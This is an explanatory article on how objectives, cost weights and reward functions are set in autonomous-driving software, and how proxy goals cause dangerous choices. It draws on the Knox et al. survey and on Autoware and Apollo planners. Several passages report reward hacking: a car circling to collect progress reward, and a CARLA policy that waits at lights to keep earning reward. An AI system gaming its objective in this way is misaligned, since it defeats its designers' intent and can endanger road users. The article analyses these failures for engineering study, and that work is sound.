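# How objectives are specified in autonomous vehicle software, and how proxy goals cause harm

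## What an objective is in driving software, and who sets it

Autonomous vehicle software chooses between actions, such as braking, holding its speed or moving over, by computing a number for each and taking the action with the best number. The *objective* of a piece of software is the quantity that its designers build it to make as large or as small as possible. Self-driving cars have objectives, and so do the route finders and ride-hailing systems that send cars around a city, with or without a human at the wheel. An objective can only include what software can measure, such as metres covered, seconds elapsed, the harshness of braking or the fare. People care about more than these measurements, including a calm ride and the safety of everyone else on the road. The action with the best number is usually also the one people would want. When it isn't, the software takes it anyway, so a car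 with no defect in its sensors or code can still do something dangerous.

### One trip through the software

A passenger outside a railway station orders a driverless taxi to a clinic four kilometres away. Four pieces of software handle the trip, and each has a score of its own. (The trip and its numbers are illustrative.)

Dispatch software decides which vehicle serves which rider. For example, one free car may be two minutes from a rider and another four. If the software scores only pickup time, it sends the nearer car. If the score also counts expected revenue, the software may send the farther car and keep the nearer one for a busier street. Managers at the ride-hailing company choose what the score counts, since that is a business decision. Neither score measures whether the car can stop safely at the pickup point.

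Routing software chooses which roads the car takes. *A Review of Learning-Based Motion Planning* (Hu, Chang and Wang, 2025) describes this as a static problem, meaning that the software solves it without considering what other drivers are doing from second to second. Each stretch of road on the map has a weight, and a standard algorithm finds the route with the lowest total. Using length as the weight gives the shortest route, and using expected travel time gives the fastest, so whoever sets the weights determines the route. When the weights are travel times, a turn across fast oncoming traffic adds only the seconds it takes, unless an engineer adds a penalty for it. The customer can influence the route slightly through settings such as "avoid tolls".

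The motion planner picks the trajectory for the next few seconds, meaning a path and the speed at each point along it. Halfway to the clinic, a delivery van is blocking the lane. The car could wait behind it, squeeze past, or swing wide into the opposite lane. The planner scores each option on terms such as progress, comfort, and distance from other objects. Engineers write these terms and tune their weights, which also reflect product managers' views on how assertive the car should feel. Some driver-assistance products let the owner choose a relaxed or aggressive style, which changes how closely the car follows the car ahead.

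Control, the lowest level, turns the trajectory into steering, throttle and brake commands. The *Survey of Deep Reinforcement Learning for Motion Planning of Autonomous Vehicles* (2020) describes its task as minimising deviation from the planner's path. The weights on the terms in a controller's objective are usually a trade secret, but Autoware Foundation's *MPC Lateral Controller*, a design document for the steering controller in an open-source driving system, lists default weights of 0.1 on lateral error (how far the car is to the side of its path), 1.0 on departures from the reference steering angle, and zero on lateral jerk (how abruptly the steering changes at speed). The developers tuned these defaults for one Lexus model at under 40 km/h, and they advise raising the weight on lateral error until the car starts to oscillate. *How to Tune Control Parameters*, from Baidu's open-source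 system Apollo, names similar quantities, including lateral error, its rate of change, and heading error. None of these terms refers to pedestrians, and a controller that exactly follows a bad trajectory gets a perfect score.

Regulators are outside this chain. They rarely write any term of an objective, but they set limits the software must respect and decide what companies have to report. Nobody in the chain sets an objective for the whole trip. The passenger wanted to get to the clinic safely, but each layer is built around a part of that goal that some team could measure.

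The division into layers is also fading. *A Survey on End-to-End Autonomous Driving Training* (Xu, Cui and colleagues, 2026) reviews systems in which a single trained model maps sensor input directly to driving actions. Such a model is a *policy*, a rule that maps what the car observes to what it does. Engineers use the objective to train the policy, which may then drive without computing any score. If the policy learns by imitating recorded drivers, engineers do not write down what good driving is. The objective is to match the recordings, so the policy learns the drivers' bad habits as well as their good ones.

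### Costs, rewards and proxies

Engineers who build motion planners usually write the objective as a *cost function*, a quantity to make small. Hu and colleagues give the general form. The planner looks n steps ahead. At each step i the car has a state xᵢ (its position and speed, for instance) and a control uᵢ (acceleration and steering), and the planner searches for the controls that minimise

J₁(x₁, u₁) + J₂(x₂, u₂) + … + Jₙ(xₙ)

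where each J is the cost of one step and the last one is the cost of where the car ends up. The search must also satisfy some conditions. The car has to move as its own dynamics allow, states and controls have to stay between upper and lower bounds, and every state has to lie in the free space, which excludes collisions. These are *hard constraints*: no gain elsewhere in the objective can buy them off. A trajectory through the parked van is out of the running however many seconds it would save.

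A designer could instead allow that trajectory but attach a large penalty to hitting the van. Then saving enough time would, in theory, outweigh the crash. Hard constraints can also fail, because they depend on the car's perception and predictions to determine which space is "free". If the sensors miss a person, the planner treats the space where that person is standing as free.

Training by trial and error uses a *reward function*, which gives the policy a reward at every time step. Training pushes the policy towards the highest average total reward per trip. *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (Knox, Allievi and colleagues, 2022) collected reward functions from published research. One of the simplest comes from a study of intersections where the car's view is blocked. It gives +1 for reaching the far side, −10 for a collision and −0.01 for each step of 0.2 seconds. Ignoring the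 discount on later rewards, a collision carries the same penalty as 200 seconds of waiting. Whoever chose those three numbers also set that trade-off, perhaps without working it out. A reward is a cost with its sign reversed, so the same arithmetic applies to a planner's weights.

A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that stands in for what people want. Nearly every term in these formulas is a proxy, and even a reasonable-looking one can go wrong. Knox and colleagues consider measuring progress as the share of the route that the car has covered, which reaches 1 at the destination. A taxi service that always drops its passengers exactly halfway would average 0.5 on this measure, and so would one that completes half its trips and cancels the rest before they start. Knox and colleagues would prefer the second service for their own commutes, and presumably everyone else would too.

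*Goodhart's law* is the observation that a measure tends to stop being a good measure once it becomes a target. For example, California's Department of Motor Vehicles required companies to report miles per disengagement, where a disengagement is an event in which the autonomous mode switches off or the safety driver takes over. The figure has some value as a rough sign of how a test programme is going, but a company could raise it by keeping to easy roads or by telling its safety drivers to wait a little longer before stepping in. Disengagements often prevent collisions, as Knox and colleagues point out, so intervening less readily can increase miles per disengagement while also increasing collisions.

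*Reward hacking* means scoring well on the written objective in a way its designers did not want. The textbook example is a car that is rewarded for progress and drives in circles to collect the reward repeatedly. This works only if the designers mistakenly reward metres gained towards the destination without subtracting metres lost. If both count equally, a full circle adds nothing. Knox and colleagues think the term is unfair because it implies the software is at fault for correctly optimising a flawed function. They also found no blatant case of such behaviour in the driving research they read. They guess that designers notice it while tuning the reward and fix it before publishing, which would leave the subtler cases in place.

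### What a full objective would contain

Knox and colleagues list eight attributes that a full driving objective would need to cover:

- progress to the destination
- time spent driving
- collisions
- obedience to the law
- fuel consumption
- wear on the vehicle
- the passenger's experience
- effects on the world outside the car, from other road users to pollution and the climate

Only some of these are easy to count. Penalties for breaking the law include fines, hours lost to police and courts, and conceivably jail time. These have no common unit, and they don't reflect the harm to everybody else. Passenger experience is even harder to measure. A driver who brakes late but safely frightens the passenger, which a count of collisions doesn't capture. A company could ask for ratings after each ride, but self-reports are biased, and Knox and colleagues wonder whether the passenger's decision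 to book again would be better evidence.

Omitting an attribute from the objective also affects how the car drives. A planner that scores progress but not comfort will accelerate hard whenever that gains a metre. The researchers judged that all ten reward functions they studied most closely were missing at least one attribute, though they call this exercise highly subjective.

Setting an objective also means deciding whose interests count. The interested parties include passengers, taxi and ride-hailing companies, manufacturers, regulators, nearby pedestrians and cyclists, residents and society at large. On the way to the clinic, their interests conflict within a few hundred metres. The passenger wants the car to get past the van, the person unloading the van wants the car to wait, the company wants the trip to end so that the next fare can begin, and residents want the car off their side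 street. Only the passenger and the company are parties to the sale, and the person unloading the van has no say in the weights unless a regulator or a conscientious engineer provides one. The right balance may also vary between regions with driving culture, so using the same weights in every city is itself a decision about that balance.

The software has to combine all this into one number to rank its options. Xu and colleagues count this compression among the basic problems of training by reward, because putting safety, comfort, efficiency and compliance into a single signal can bias optimisation and create a gap between test scores and safety on the road. The usual method is a weighted sum, with weights that designers adjust until the behaviour looks right. Knox and colleagues suggest money as a common unit instead. US government agencies already put a price on small changes in the risk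 of death, using the value of a statistical life, which was $11.6 million at the Department of Transportation in 2020. At that price, adding a one-in-a-million risk of killing someone costs $11.60. A weighted sum that includes both collisions and travel time also implies some such price, though many people will dislike seeing it written in dollars.

### Telling a wrong objective from other faults

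When a car does something dangerous, its objective is only one possible cause. The objective is at fault if a perfect optimiser of the written objective would have done the same thing. Otherwise, the fault lies in perception, prediction, a bug, or a human error or decision, such as a safety driver's inattention or a manager's choice to send cars out in fog.

Perfect optimisers do not exist, but engineers can still test whether poor behaviour comes from the reward function or the learning algorithm. Ng (2022), in *Machine Learning Yearning*, a draft handbook for machine learning teams, describes an "Optimization Verification test" and applies it to a helicopter that learns to land with its engine off. The software's landings are rougher than a human pilot's, so the engineer computes the reward for a landing by each. If the pilot's landing scores higher, the reward function has ranked the two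 correctly and the learning algorithm has failed to find the better one. If the software's landing scores as high or higher, the reward function is wrong, and a stronger algorithm would not help. The pilot's landing need not be the best possible, but it must be clearly better than the software's.

Suppose the taxi squeezed past the van and came within 40 centimetres of the person unloading it, where a careful driver would have waited six seconds. Engineers can score both options with the planner's own cost function, using the person's true position. Waiting might score 6.0, all for lost time, and passing 3.5, with 2.5 for closeness and 1.0 for the swerve (these figures are also illustrative). The planner picks the lower score, so it did what its designers asked for, and the weights need to be changed. If passing had scored 9.0, waiting would have had the lower score, and engineers would have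 to look elsewhere for the cause.

Ng has a second procedure for that search. Engineers replace the output of one component at a time with a correct version made by hand, and rerun the rest. They first give the software the exact positions of the other cars. If it then plans a much better path, car detection was at fault. If not, they do the same for pedestrians. If the path is still poor when every input is correct, the fault is in the planner, and comparing the two scores shows whether the problem is its objective or its search. Ng also describes a case in which every component does as well as a human would with the same inputs, but the car still drives badly because the pipeline doesn't give the planner something it needs, such as the lane markings. The fault is then in the pipeline's design.

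Even in the best conditions, the test judges only one event. An objective that ranked waiting above passing on this street may rank them the other way round on the next, so tracing one error to a bad sensor does not show that the objective is sound in general. Ng advises running the comparison over many errors to see what share is due to each cause. The test also requires agreement on which behaviour was better, which is easy to reach for a near miss and much harder for a car that merely dawdled.

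People outside the company usually lack the information to run this comparison. They need the cost function with its weights, which companies rarely publish, and the car's own record of what it perceived, which companies rarely hand over. A bystander's video can show a car passing too close to someone, but not whether the software mistook the person for a signpost or recognized the person and set too low a penalty for passing close. Academic papers often omit necessary details too. Of the ten that Knox and colleagues examined closely, only one thoroughly described its reward function, discount factor, stopping conditions and time step. For the rest, they had to correspond with the researchers. Many of the papers also reported how often the trained car crashed but not how well it scored on its own reward, so a reader cannot tell weak training from a bad reward.

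Learned planners make matters worse because, according to Hu and colleagues, they are hard to verify and debug, even for their builders. A single network that turns camera images into steering commands may have no separate pedestrian detector whose output an engineer could correct by hand. If a company's cars do the same odd thing on many streets, in clear weather and with nothing hidden from view, outsiders can still infer that the objective is the more likely explanation. For a single crash, the public usually has to wait for an official investigation with access to the company's records, like the one after a pedestrian's death in Tempe, Arizona, in 2018.

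## How a motion planner weighs speed, comfort and risk

The motion planner may make several thousand plans during a ten-minute taxi ride. It calculates each one using the same kind of sum, which penalizes lost seconds, harsh braking and the chance of hitting someone.

### One planning cycle

Suppose the taxi from the station is 40 metres behind the parked van. The planner starts by generating candidate trajectories. Apollo's lattice planner combines a set of sideways movements with a set of speed profiles. According to a developer's notes on its code, *Apollo Lattice Planner学习记录*, there are twelve sideways movements, which end on the car's reference line or half a metre to either side after 10, 20, 40 or 80 metres. Going wide around a van takes more than half a metre, so that trajectory would have to come from another reference line, such as one in the next lane. Other planners have far longer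 lists. *AXE* (Lim, Lee et al., 2026) describes a planner that scores 8,192 four-second candidates, which the researchers obtained by clustering recorded driving. The list contains no tight U-turns, so that planner cannot make one, whatever its weights.

The planner also needs to predict where other road users will be. *An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022) uses a neural network that predicts each road user's most likely path, with a bell-shaped spread of uncertainty around it. The software then uses that spread and the road users' shapes to compute the chance of a collision at each moment of each candidate trajectory.

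Before scoring the candidates, Autoware's *Behavior Path Sampling Based Planner* discards any that would hit a static obstacle, bend too sharply or leave the drivable area. It then scores the rest and passes the best-scoring one to the control software. The car follows that candidate for a fraction of a second before the planner discards the remainder and plans again from new observations. The next plan therefore accounts for someone who steps out from behind the van. If every candidate is discarded before scoring, the car currently stops suddenly, according to the documentation for Autoware's *Path Sampler*.

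Some planners improve one trajectory step by step instead of choosing from a list. *Baidu Apollo EM Motion Planner* (Fan, Zhu and colleagues, 2018) describes one that alternates between adjusting the path and adjusting the speed, then compares the results for different lanes. A cost function still determines which adjustments count as improvements.

Some systems have safeguards beyond the planner's weights to protect people near the vehicle. Autoware's *Planning component design* puts a separate validation stage after the planner, which checks the trajectory and can trigger an emergency response. This stage is meant to keep a minimum level of safety even when users replace the planning modules.

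### The weighted sum

For a candidate trajectory u, a simple version of the total cost is

J(u) = w₁T(u) + w₂A(u) + w₃D(u) + w₄P(u)

T is the delay in seconds, compared with driving at the target speed. A is discomfort, which engineers often compute by adding up the squares of the jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes), so that one hard jolt counts more than several mild ones. D is how far the car strays from the centre of its lane, and P is the probability of a collision. Each w is a weight, and only the ratios between the weights matter, because doubling all four changes no decision.

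Autoware's trajectory ranker, an open-source module, has six built-in terms: distance travelled, lateral acceleration, jerk, time to collision, deviation from the preferred lanes, and consistency of steering. By default it places 16 points on each candidate trajectory, half a second apart, and computes every term at every point. It multiplies the results by a weight for each term and by a factor that shrinks with time, then adds them up. The ranker has no term for the probability of a collision and instead uses time to collision, the number of seconds before the car would hit something.

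Apollo's developers have published default weights for their lattice planner. A developer's post, *Lattice Planner规划算法权重* ("Weights of the Lattice Planner algorithm"), reproduces these from a copy of the source code, which Apollo may have changed since:

| Term | Default weight |
|---|---|
| Travel along the road | 10 |
| Sideways comfort | 10 |
| Collision along the road | 5 |
| Driving on a non-priority reference line | 5 |
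| Sideways offset | 2 |
| Centripetal acceleration in curves | 1.5 |
| Jerk along the road | 1 |

Apollo's weights alone don't show how much each objective affects the planner's choice, because each weight multiplies a quantity with its own unit and range. The weight on progress is twice the weight on collisions, but a collision term that runs up to 1,000 would still far outweigh a travel term that runs up to 10. The round numbers suggest that engineers chose the weights by judgement and tuning, since a calculation from injury data would be unlikely to produce exactly 10, 5 and 2.

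### The price of a collision

If the weight on delay is 1, every other weight is a price in seconds. Suppose the taxi can pass the van at full speed or slow down first. Passing at full speed saves 2 seconds but raises the chance of hitting someone from 1 in a million to 10 in a million. (These numbers, and the others in this example, are illustrative.) If the two options are equally comfortable and equally well centred, the planner keeps its speed when

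w₄ × 9/1,000,000 < 2

The planner drives past at full speed if its penalty for a collision is less than its penalty for about 222,000 seconds, or 62 hours, of delay. If the passenger's time is valued at $20 an hour, this threshold is about $1,235, so the planner would keep its speed with a collision penalty of $1,000 but slow down with one of $1,500.

Few people would defend valuing a pedestrian collision at $1,235. The US Department of Transportation uses a value of $11.6 million per death. At that value, if every such collision were fatal, the added risk would cost about $104, while the two seconds would be worth about one cent.

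A comfort term discourages a planner from slowing down, because it penalizes braking. If it penalizes the braking as much as one second of delay, the collision penalty above which the planner slows down rises from 222,000 seconds to 333,000. A planner with a collision penalty of 300,000 seconds would therefore stop slowing down once an engineer added the comfort term.

A set of weights implies how much delay is worth accepting to reduce risk by a given amount. To calculate this, engineers can look for two candidate trajectories with equal total scores, one faster and one safer, and divide the difference in delay by the difference in risk.

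A sensible price on collisions has no effect if the predicted probability of a collision is zero. Suppose the prediction software reports probabilities to three decimal places. Then 1 in a million and 10 in a million both become 0.000, the collision term disappears from both candidates, and the planner picks the one that saves two seconds, even if a collision is priced at a trillion dollars. At $11.6 million per collision, the software would have to distinguish risks about one in a billion apart to weigh two seconds correctly. Planners that use only each person's most likely path also treat small risks as zero. Someone unloading a van will most likely stay beside it, so these planners ignore the chance that the person steps into the road. A person hidden behind the van has no predicted path at all, so a time-to-collision term is the same for a fast pass and a slow one unless other software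 estimates who might be there.

Setting a very high price on collisions causes the opposite fault. Suppose that moving off gains 8 seconds of progress and carries a 1 in 10 million chance of some collision, while the planner counts standing still as free of risk. The planner then stays put whenever the price of a collision exceeds the value of 80 million seconds, or about $444,000. If an engineer prices every possible scrape as a death, at $11.6 million, the price is far above that threshold. Each wait loses only a few seconds, but the planner repeats the comparison in the next cycle and gets the same answer, so the taxi never leaves the station. Geisslinger and colleagues call this the freezing robot problem, and conclude that driving at all means accepting some residual risk.

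### Faults that come with adding things up

When a cost function omits a factor, the planner can choose trajectories that do badly on it. The planner that Lim and colleagues built for a simulation challenge ranks candidates by predicted collisions, staying on the drivable area, progress, and similarity to recorded driving. The labels used to train it do not include the state of traffic lights, so Lim and colleagues warn that it "can proceed through a red light". Its selection score also omits comfort, so its trajectories can be less smooth than a human's. A missing term does no harm if another part of the software handles the omitted factor. For example, Autoware's ranker has no traffic-light term either, but Autoware's rule-based planner has a separate module that stops the car at red lights.

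Combining terms with different units can also distort their weights. Autoware's ranker scales each term by an expected maximum that engineers set in a configuration file, and this maximum acts as a hidden weight. If the maximum for time to collision is 10 seconds, the difference between being 2 and 4 seconds from impact counts for 0.2. If someone changes the maximum to 100 seconds, the same difference counts for 0.02, which has the same effect as cutting the weight on time to collision by 90%. Large ratios between weights can also look worse than they are. Autoware's trajectory optimizer has default weights of 1 for smoothness and 0.001 for lateral error, but their effect depends on the size of the quantities they multiply.

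Designers can also penalise the same thing more than once. Knox and colleagues check reward functions for redundant terms, and the check works equally well on a planner's cost function. Suppose the function penalises delay, distance not covered, and driving below the target speed, all of which measure slowness. If each term counts the 2 seconds at the van in full, the planner counts 6 seconds, and the break-even penalty for a collision triples to about 667,000 seconds. Overlap can also be less obvious. When a car swings around a van, its lateral acceleration, its deviation from the preferred lane and its changes in steering can all rise at once, so Autoware's ranker may penalise leaving more room around the van more heavily than any one weight suggests.

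Planners also count costs only up to their planning horizon. Autoware's ranker covers 7.5 seconds by default, and the planner in *AXE* covers 4, in which a car at 50 km/h travels about 56 metres. With a 4-second horizon, a manoeuvre that leads to trouble in the fifth second incurs no cost for it. Weights that shrink with time shorten the effective horizon further. If each half-second step counts for 80% as much as the one before (an illustrative figure), a hazard six seconds ahead gets only 7% of its full weight. Gentle braking would reduce comfort now, so the planner delays it. The hazard's cost grows as it gets closer, and the car brakes late and hard. Discounting is still reasonable because predictions six seconds ahead are often wrong, and a car that gave them full weight would brake for many things that never happen.

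Engineers tune the weights on test rides, which reveal discomfort much better than danger. A passenger feels every jolt, but if the chance of a collision is 10 in a million for each parked van, a car has a 99% chance of passing 1,000 vans without hitting anyone. Suppose test riders complain that the taxi brakes for every parked van, and an engineer lowers the collision weight until the complaints stop. The penalty for a collision may have dropped from the equivalent of $5,000 to $1,000, though nobody computed either number. Knox and colleagues found no documented procedure for judging whether one objective is better than another.

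### Whose risk the planner counts

A single collision probability leaves out who gets hurt, and a crash that dents a taxi can kill a cyclist. Geisslinger and colleagues therefore compute a separate risk for each road user, by multiplying the probability of a collision by the estimated harm to that person on a scale from 0 to 1. They use the highest value along the trajectory. Harm depends mainly on how much the collision would change the person's speed:

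Δv_A = m_B / (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 v_A v_B cos α)

Here m is mass, v is speed, and α is the angle of the collision between A and B. If a 1,800 kg taxi travelling at 36 km/h hits a stationary cyclist, and the cyclist and bicycle together weigh 90 kg, the cyclist's speed changes by about 34 km/h and the taxi's by less than 2 km/h. The researchers used US crash records to convert these changes into a probability of serious injury. They deliberately left out age, gender and property damage.

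The risk part of their cost function is

J_risk = w_B J_B + w_E J_E + w_M J_M − w_B J_R

J_B is the average risk across all road users and J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of them. J_M is the worst harm anyone could suffer, however unlikely, raised to a power γ. J_R discounts the risk to people who are responsible for the danger, for instance because they broke a traffic rule. The planner adds comfort and mobility costs to get the total. It also has a maximum acceptable risk. A trajectory may exceed this maximum only if no valid alternative exists, and in that case the planner ignores comfort and mobility.

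The researchers compared this ethical planner with a "selfish" one, which counted only the car's own risk, and a standard one, which did not count risk at all. In 2,000 simulated scenarios, both planners that counted risk reduced it for everyone. Among the 100 highest risks in each group, risks to the car were about the same under the ethical and selfish planners, but risks to others, especially pedestrians and cyclists, were clearly lower under the ethical one. Injuries in the simulated crashes, which are weaker evidence, broadly followed the same pattern, but the total harm to pedestrians and cyclists was similar under the ethical and selfish planners. Geisslinger and colleagues attributed this to inaccuracies in the risk model and the small number of crashes. The Technical University of Munich (TUM) said in a press release that tests on real streets with a research vehicle called EDGAR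 would follow.

Kirchmair and Paulo (2023) criticised the paper in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms*. Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues (2026), in *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics*, summarise the objections in the debate, which are that the planner takes some ethical principles out of context and that its principles may directly oppose each other in certain scenarios. In a made-up example of such a conflict, one trajectory gives two people risks of 1 and 3 in a million, and another gives each of them a risk of 4 in a million. The second is worse for both people and raises the average risk from 2 to 4 in a million, but it removes the difference of 2 between them. If the average and the difference have equal weights, the two trajectories tie on these terms.

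The formula's terms are also on different scales. The worst-harm term might be 0.5 when the average risk is a few millionths, and γ would have to be about 18 to make them equal. In the 2022 version of the paper, J_B is an average but J_R is a sum. With ten road users, J_B counts one-tenth of each person's risk, while J_R subtracts two-tenths of the risk to someone with a responsibility of 0.2. On these two terms alone, the planner would score better by putting that person in more danger, which the researchers say their choice of weight prevents. Dividing J_R by the number of road users would fix this. The simulations left responsibility out, so they could not have exposed the error.

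Geisslinger and colleagues weighted all principles equally in their simulations and left the final values of the weights and the maximum acceptable risk to a future social consensus. Until there is one, whoever ships the planner has to choose these values, and passengers have a personal incentive to prefer cars that protect them first.

Tolksdorf and colleagues object that the earlier planner estimates risk only from the automated car's point of view. Suppose the taxi overtakes a slower car and cuts in front of it. The taxi's sensors may show that the gap is safe, but the other driver may not have seen the taxi coming through the blind spot. Tolksdorf and colleagues' planner computes collision risk from the taxi's side and, separately, from each other road user's side, using an estimate of how well that person can predict the taxi's movements. It can minimise the taxi's risk, the others'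 risk, or the average of the two.

They ran these versions on 683 simulated scenarios. Compared with the version that minimised only the car's own risk, the averaging version increased the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% and reduced the risk to each of the other road users by 8.4% to 22.3%. It barely reduced the car's progress. At T-junctions, which made up 547 of the scenarios, the car covered about 52 metres on average under both versions, differing by roughly 1% at most. Minimising only the others' risk gave the worst overall result, because it put the car in considerably more danger without consistently making anyone else safer than the averaging version did.

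These percentages measure how far the planner lowered its own estimate of risk, which it was minimising, not how many people it would hurt. As in the Munich simulations, the other road users kept to their paths whatever the car did. The researchers also set by hand how uncertain the other drivers were about the car's movements, because models that could estimate this are still at an early stage. In one merging scenario, the car accelerated into a narrow gap when this uncertainty was low, and slowed down to merge into a larger gap when it was moderate or high. A car that overestimated how well other drivers could predict its movements might therefore take the narrow gap in front of someone who had not seen it.

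## Errors in the reward functions used to train driving policies

*Reinforcement learning*, or training by trial and error, uses a reward function before the policy drives on the road, whereas a motion planner uses its cost function while driving. The policy drives many thousands of simulated trips, at first almost at random, and the training software makes actions followed by high rewards more likely. If the reward function gives a dangerous trip a higher *return*, or sum of rewards, than a safe one, the policy learns to drive dangerously.

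### A survey of early reward functions

Knox and colleagues reviewed 19 papers on training driving policies this way, all from 2017 to 2020. They included every such paper they found at the leading robotics and machine learning venues, and some from venues that specialise in autonomous driving. They arbitrarily chose ten for close study. Their eight checks look for the following problems, some of which are definite faults and some only warnings:

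| Problem | Status | What the survey found |
|---|---|---|
| Hints about how to drive, with no guarantee that they do no harm | Fault | 13 of 19 papers rewarded hints |
| Ranking two trips the opposite way from people | Fault | 7 of 9 reward functions ranked a crash above staying parked |
| Tolerating too much risk | Fault | None of 9 set a stricter standard than a drunk 16–17-year-old's driving |
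| Loopholes that a policy can learn | Fault | One mild case |
| Missing attributes | Fault | All 10, by a subjective judgement |
| Counting the same outcome twice | Warning | No count |
| Tuning the reward by trial and error | Warning | All 8 whose designers described their process |
| Incomplete description of the task | Warning | 9 of 10 |

All eight teams that described their process wrote a reward function, trained a policy, watched it drive, changed the weights or terms, and repeated this until they liked the result. Knox and colleagues object that tuning this way fits the reward function to one training algorithm and one length of training. They suspect that designers then train the final policy for longer, without having checked what the weights do when training runs for that long. They accept tuning when watching the car changes the designer's mind about what good driving is, or when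 the designer adjusts only the hints that guide learning and keeps them separate from the real objective.

### Hints about how to drive

Much of a trip's value comes when the passenger arrives. A policy that is still driving at random almost never gets there, so a reward for arriving gives it very little to learn from. Designers therefore add smaller rewards along the way for behaviour that usually helps, a practice called *reward shaping*. The reward functions in the surveyed papers favoured staying near the centre of the lane, steering straight, overtaking, and keeping away from other vehicles. Some penalised changing lanes.

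Each of these is sensible most of the time, but each can discourage good driving. A taxi behind a parked van has to leave the centre of its lane to get past. A penalty for changing lanes applies even when the car is moving away from an erratic pedestrian. Liang and colleagues' reward function, one of the ten, deducts 100 points for hitting a vehicle or a pedestrian, and another 100 for every tenth of a second in the opposite lane. One second in the opposite lane therefore loses as many points as ten collisions, although a collision also ends the trip, so the car loses the points for speed that it would have earned later. Jaritz and colleagues, who trained a car for a racing game, reported that it missed the best line partly because their reward kept it near the centre of the track. This is the mild loophole in the table.

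Shaping is safe, in the technical sense, if the hints do not change which policies are best. One way to ensure this is to give each position a number, such as the kilometres covered towards the clinic, and to reward only changes in that number. The taxi gains a point for each kilometre forward and loses one for each kilometre back. When the trip ends, for whatever reason, the software subtracts any remaining points. The hints then add up to zero over every complete trip, so only the real objective affects how policies rank, but the policy still gets feedback at every step. With discounted rewards, the sum needs a small correction. Without the final subtraction, a taxi that crashes two kilometres along the route would keep two points.

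Knox and colleagues closely studied ten papers, eight of which used hints in their reward functions. None of the eight separated the hints from the real objective or discussed whether they were safe, and only two acknowledged using them.

### A crash compared with a parked car

The survey's simplest test compares a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that never leaves its parking space. Knox and colleagues presume that any stakeholder would prefer the parked car. They could estimate both returns for only nine of the ten reward functions, because collisions seemed to be impossible in the tenth paper's task. Seven of those nine gave the higher return to the car that crashed.

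Some reward functions penalize collisions very little compared with what they give for driving. Chen, Yuan and Tomizuka's reward function for a roundabout gives up to 5 points for speed every tenth of a second and takes off 10 for a collision, so two-tenths of a second at the ideal speed offsets the penalty for a crash. On a 125-metre trip, a car that crashes halfway earns about 600 points, while one that stays parked loses 50. The reward function published in 2017 with CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, gives one point per metre. According to Knox and colleagues, it takes off 0.00002 points for total collision damage, which is what the car earns by moving 0.02 millimetres.

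To get these figures, Knox and colleagues had to assume speeds and route lengths, and they left out the discount that most of the papers applied to later rewards. Neither the assumptions nor the omission is likely to close a gap of hundreds of points. But the test doesn't show that the trained cars were indifferent to crashing. Arriving was worth about 1,225 points at the roundabout, so a policy able to arrive safely was strongly rewarded for doing so. The fault matters when safe arrival is uncertain, because this reward function never favors staying put.

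### The crash rate at which driving and parking tie

In the two reward functions that passed, a successful trip has the highest return, a parked car comes next, and a crash is worst. These can still tolerate too much risk. Suppose that a policy completes a trip with probability p and otherwise crashes halfway. If G is the return, driving and parking are equally good on average when

G(idle) = p G(success) + (1 − p) G(crash)

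Solving for p gives

p = [G(idle) − G(crash)] / [G(success) − G(crash)]

This is the *indifference point*. To turn it into a distance, count what happens for each crash. There are p/(1 − p) successful trips, each of length L, and the trip that ends in the crash covers half of L. The distance per collision is therefore

d = (p/(1 − p) + 0.5) × L

Suppose an engineer gives an autonomous taxi 10 points for completing a four-kilometre trip, −40 for a crash, and 0 for staying parked. (These numbers are illustrative.) Driving and staying parked then have the same average return when the taxi completes 80% of its trips, or four trips for each crash. If crashes happen halfway through a trip on average, this equals one crash every 18 km (4.5 × 4 km). A policy that crashes every 20 km would therefore get a higher average return than one that leaves the taxi parked.

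The two published reward functions had even lower thresholds. For the earlier example of a reward function for occluded intersections (+1 for crossing, −10 for a collision), Knox and colleagues got p = 0.83, or about five safe crossings per crash, which is 0.11 km per collision. Cai and colleagues' reward function for driving through crowds came out strictest, at 1.02 km. (The published working for it contains a slip: it gives the crash a return of −516, but the formula gives about −2,342, and only that figure leads to 1.02 km.)

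Knox and colleagues estimated the crash rate of drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17 by multiplying the rate of police-reported crashes for that age group by 37. Their estimate implies that a drunk teenager drives about 2,000 km between crashes. Even under the strictest of the nine reward functions, a policy that crashed 2,000 times as often as that teenager would score as well by driving as by parking. To set the taxi's threshold at 2,000 km, the engineer would have to raise the crash penalty from 40 to about 5,000. Matching a sober teenager's roughly 75,000 km would require a penalty of about 190,000.

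The comparison is rough because simulators count every contact while police reports miss many scrapes, and because the occluded-intersection task covers only 20 metres of road where collisions are likely. The result for Cai and colleagues' reward function also depends on how the parked car is scored. That function subtracts one point per second, and Knox and colleagues gave the parked car −120 by stopping the clock after 120 seconds. If the parked car scored 0 instead, it would outscore even a successful trip, which scores −31, so no crash rate would be low enough to justify driving. The intersection result depends less on this choice, since scoring the parked car at 0 only moves the threshold from 0.11 km to 0.26 km.

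The threshold is the highest crash rate at which the reward function still favours driving. It doesn't predict how often a trained car will crash, because a skilled policy may crash far less often.

### Why designers keep the penalty small

Designers have a practical reason to keep collision penalties mild, since a large penalty can cause a version of the freezing robot problem during training. Suppose the engineer does set the taxi's penalty at 5,000, and the policy has learned to complete 99 trips out of 100. Its average return is 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 5,000, or about −40, so it would do better by staying parked. Training then pushes the policy towards not moving. Because a parked car gets no driving practice, the policy can remain stuck there even though a better driver would earn a positive return.

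Knox and colleagues reply that the right crash penalty for training depends on how well the policy currently drives, whereas the real objective should not. They suggest starting with a policy that already drives reasonably well, or starting with a small penalty and raising it as the policy improves. In the taxi example, a policy that crashes on half its trips breaks even at a penalty of 10, and one that crashes on 1 trip in 100 breaks even at 990. For a policy that crashes on 1 trip in 1,000, driving is better than parking even at the full penalty of 5,000. The smaller early penalties then serve as temporary shaping, and training ends on the real objective. Knox and colleagues proposed this approach but left it to others to show that it works.

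### A single reward for completing the route

Since the survey, some researchers have moved to simpler rewards and much more training in simulation. In *CaRL*, Jaeger, Dauner and colleagues (2025) began with an older planner called Roach, whose reward function compares the car's speed, position and heading with desired values from hand-written rules. At a red light the desired speed is zero, so a stationary car keeps earning reward. Traffic lights in the CARLA simulator are red most of the time, and the policy sometimes learned to stay stopped when the light turned green and wait for the next red. In many training runs the policy eventually stopped doing this, but the finished policy still slowed down as it approached green lights.

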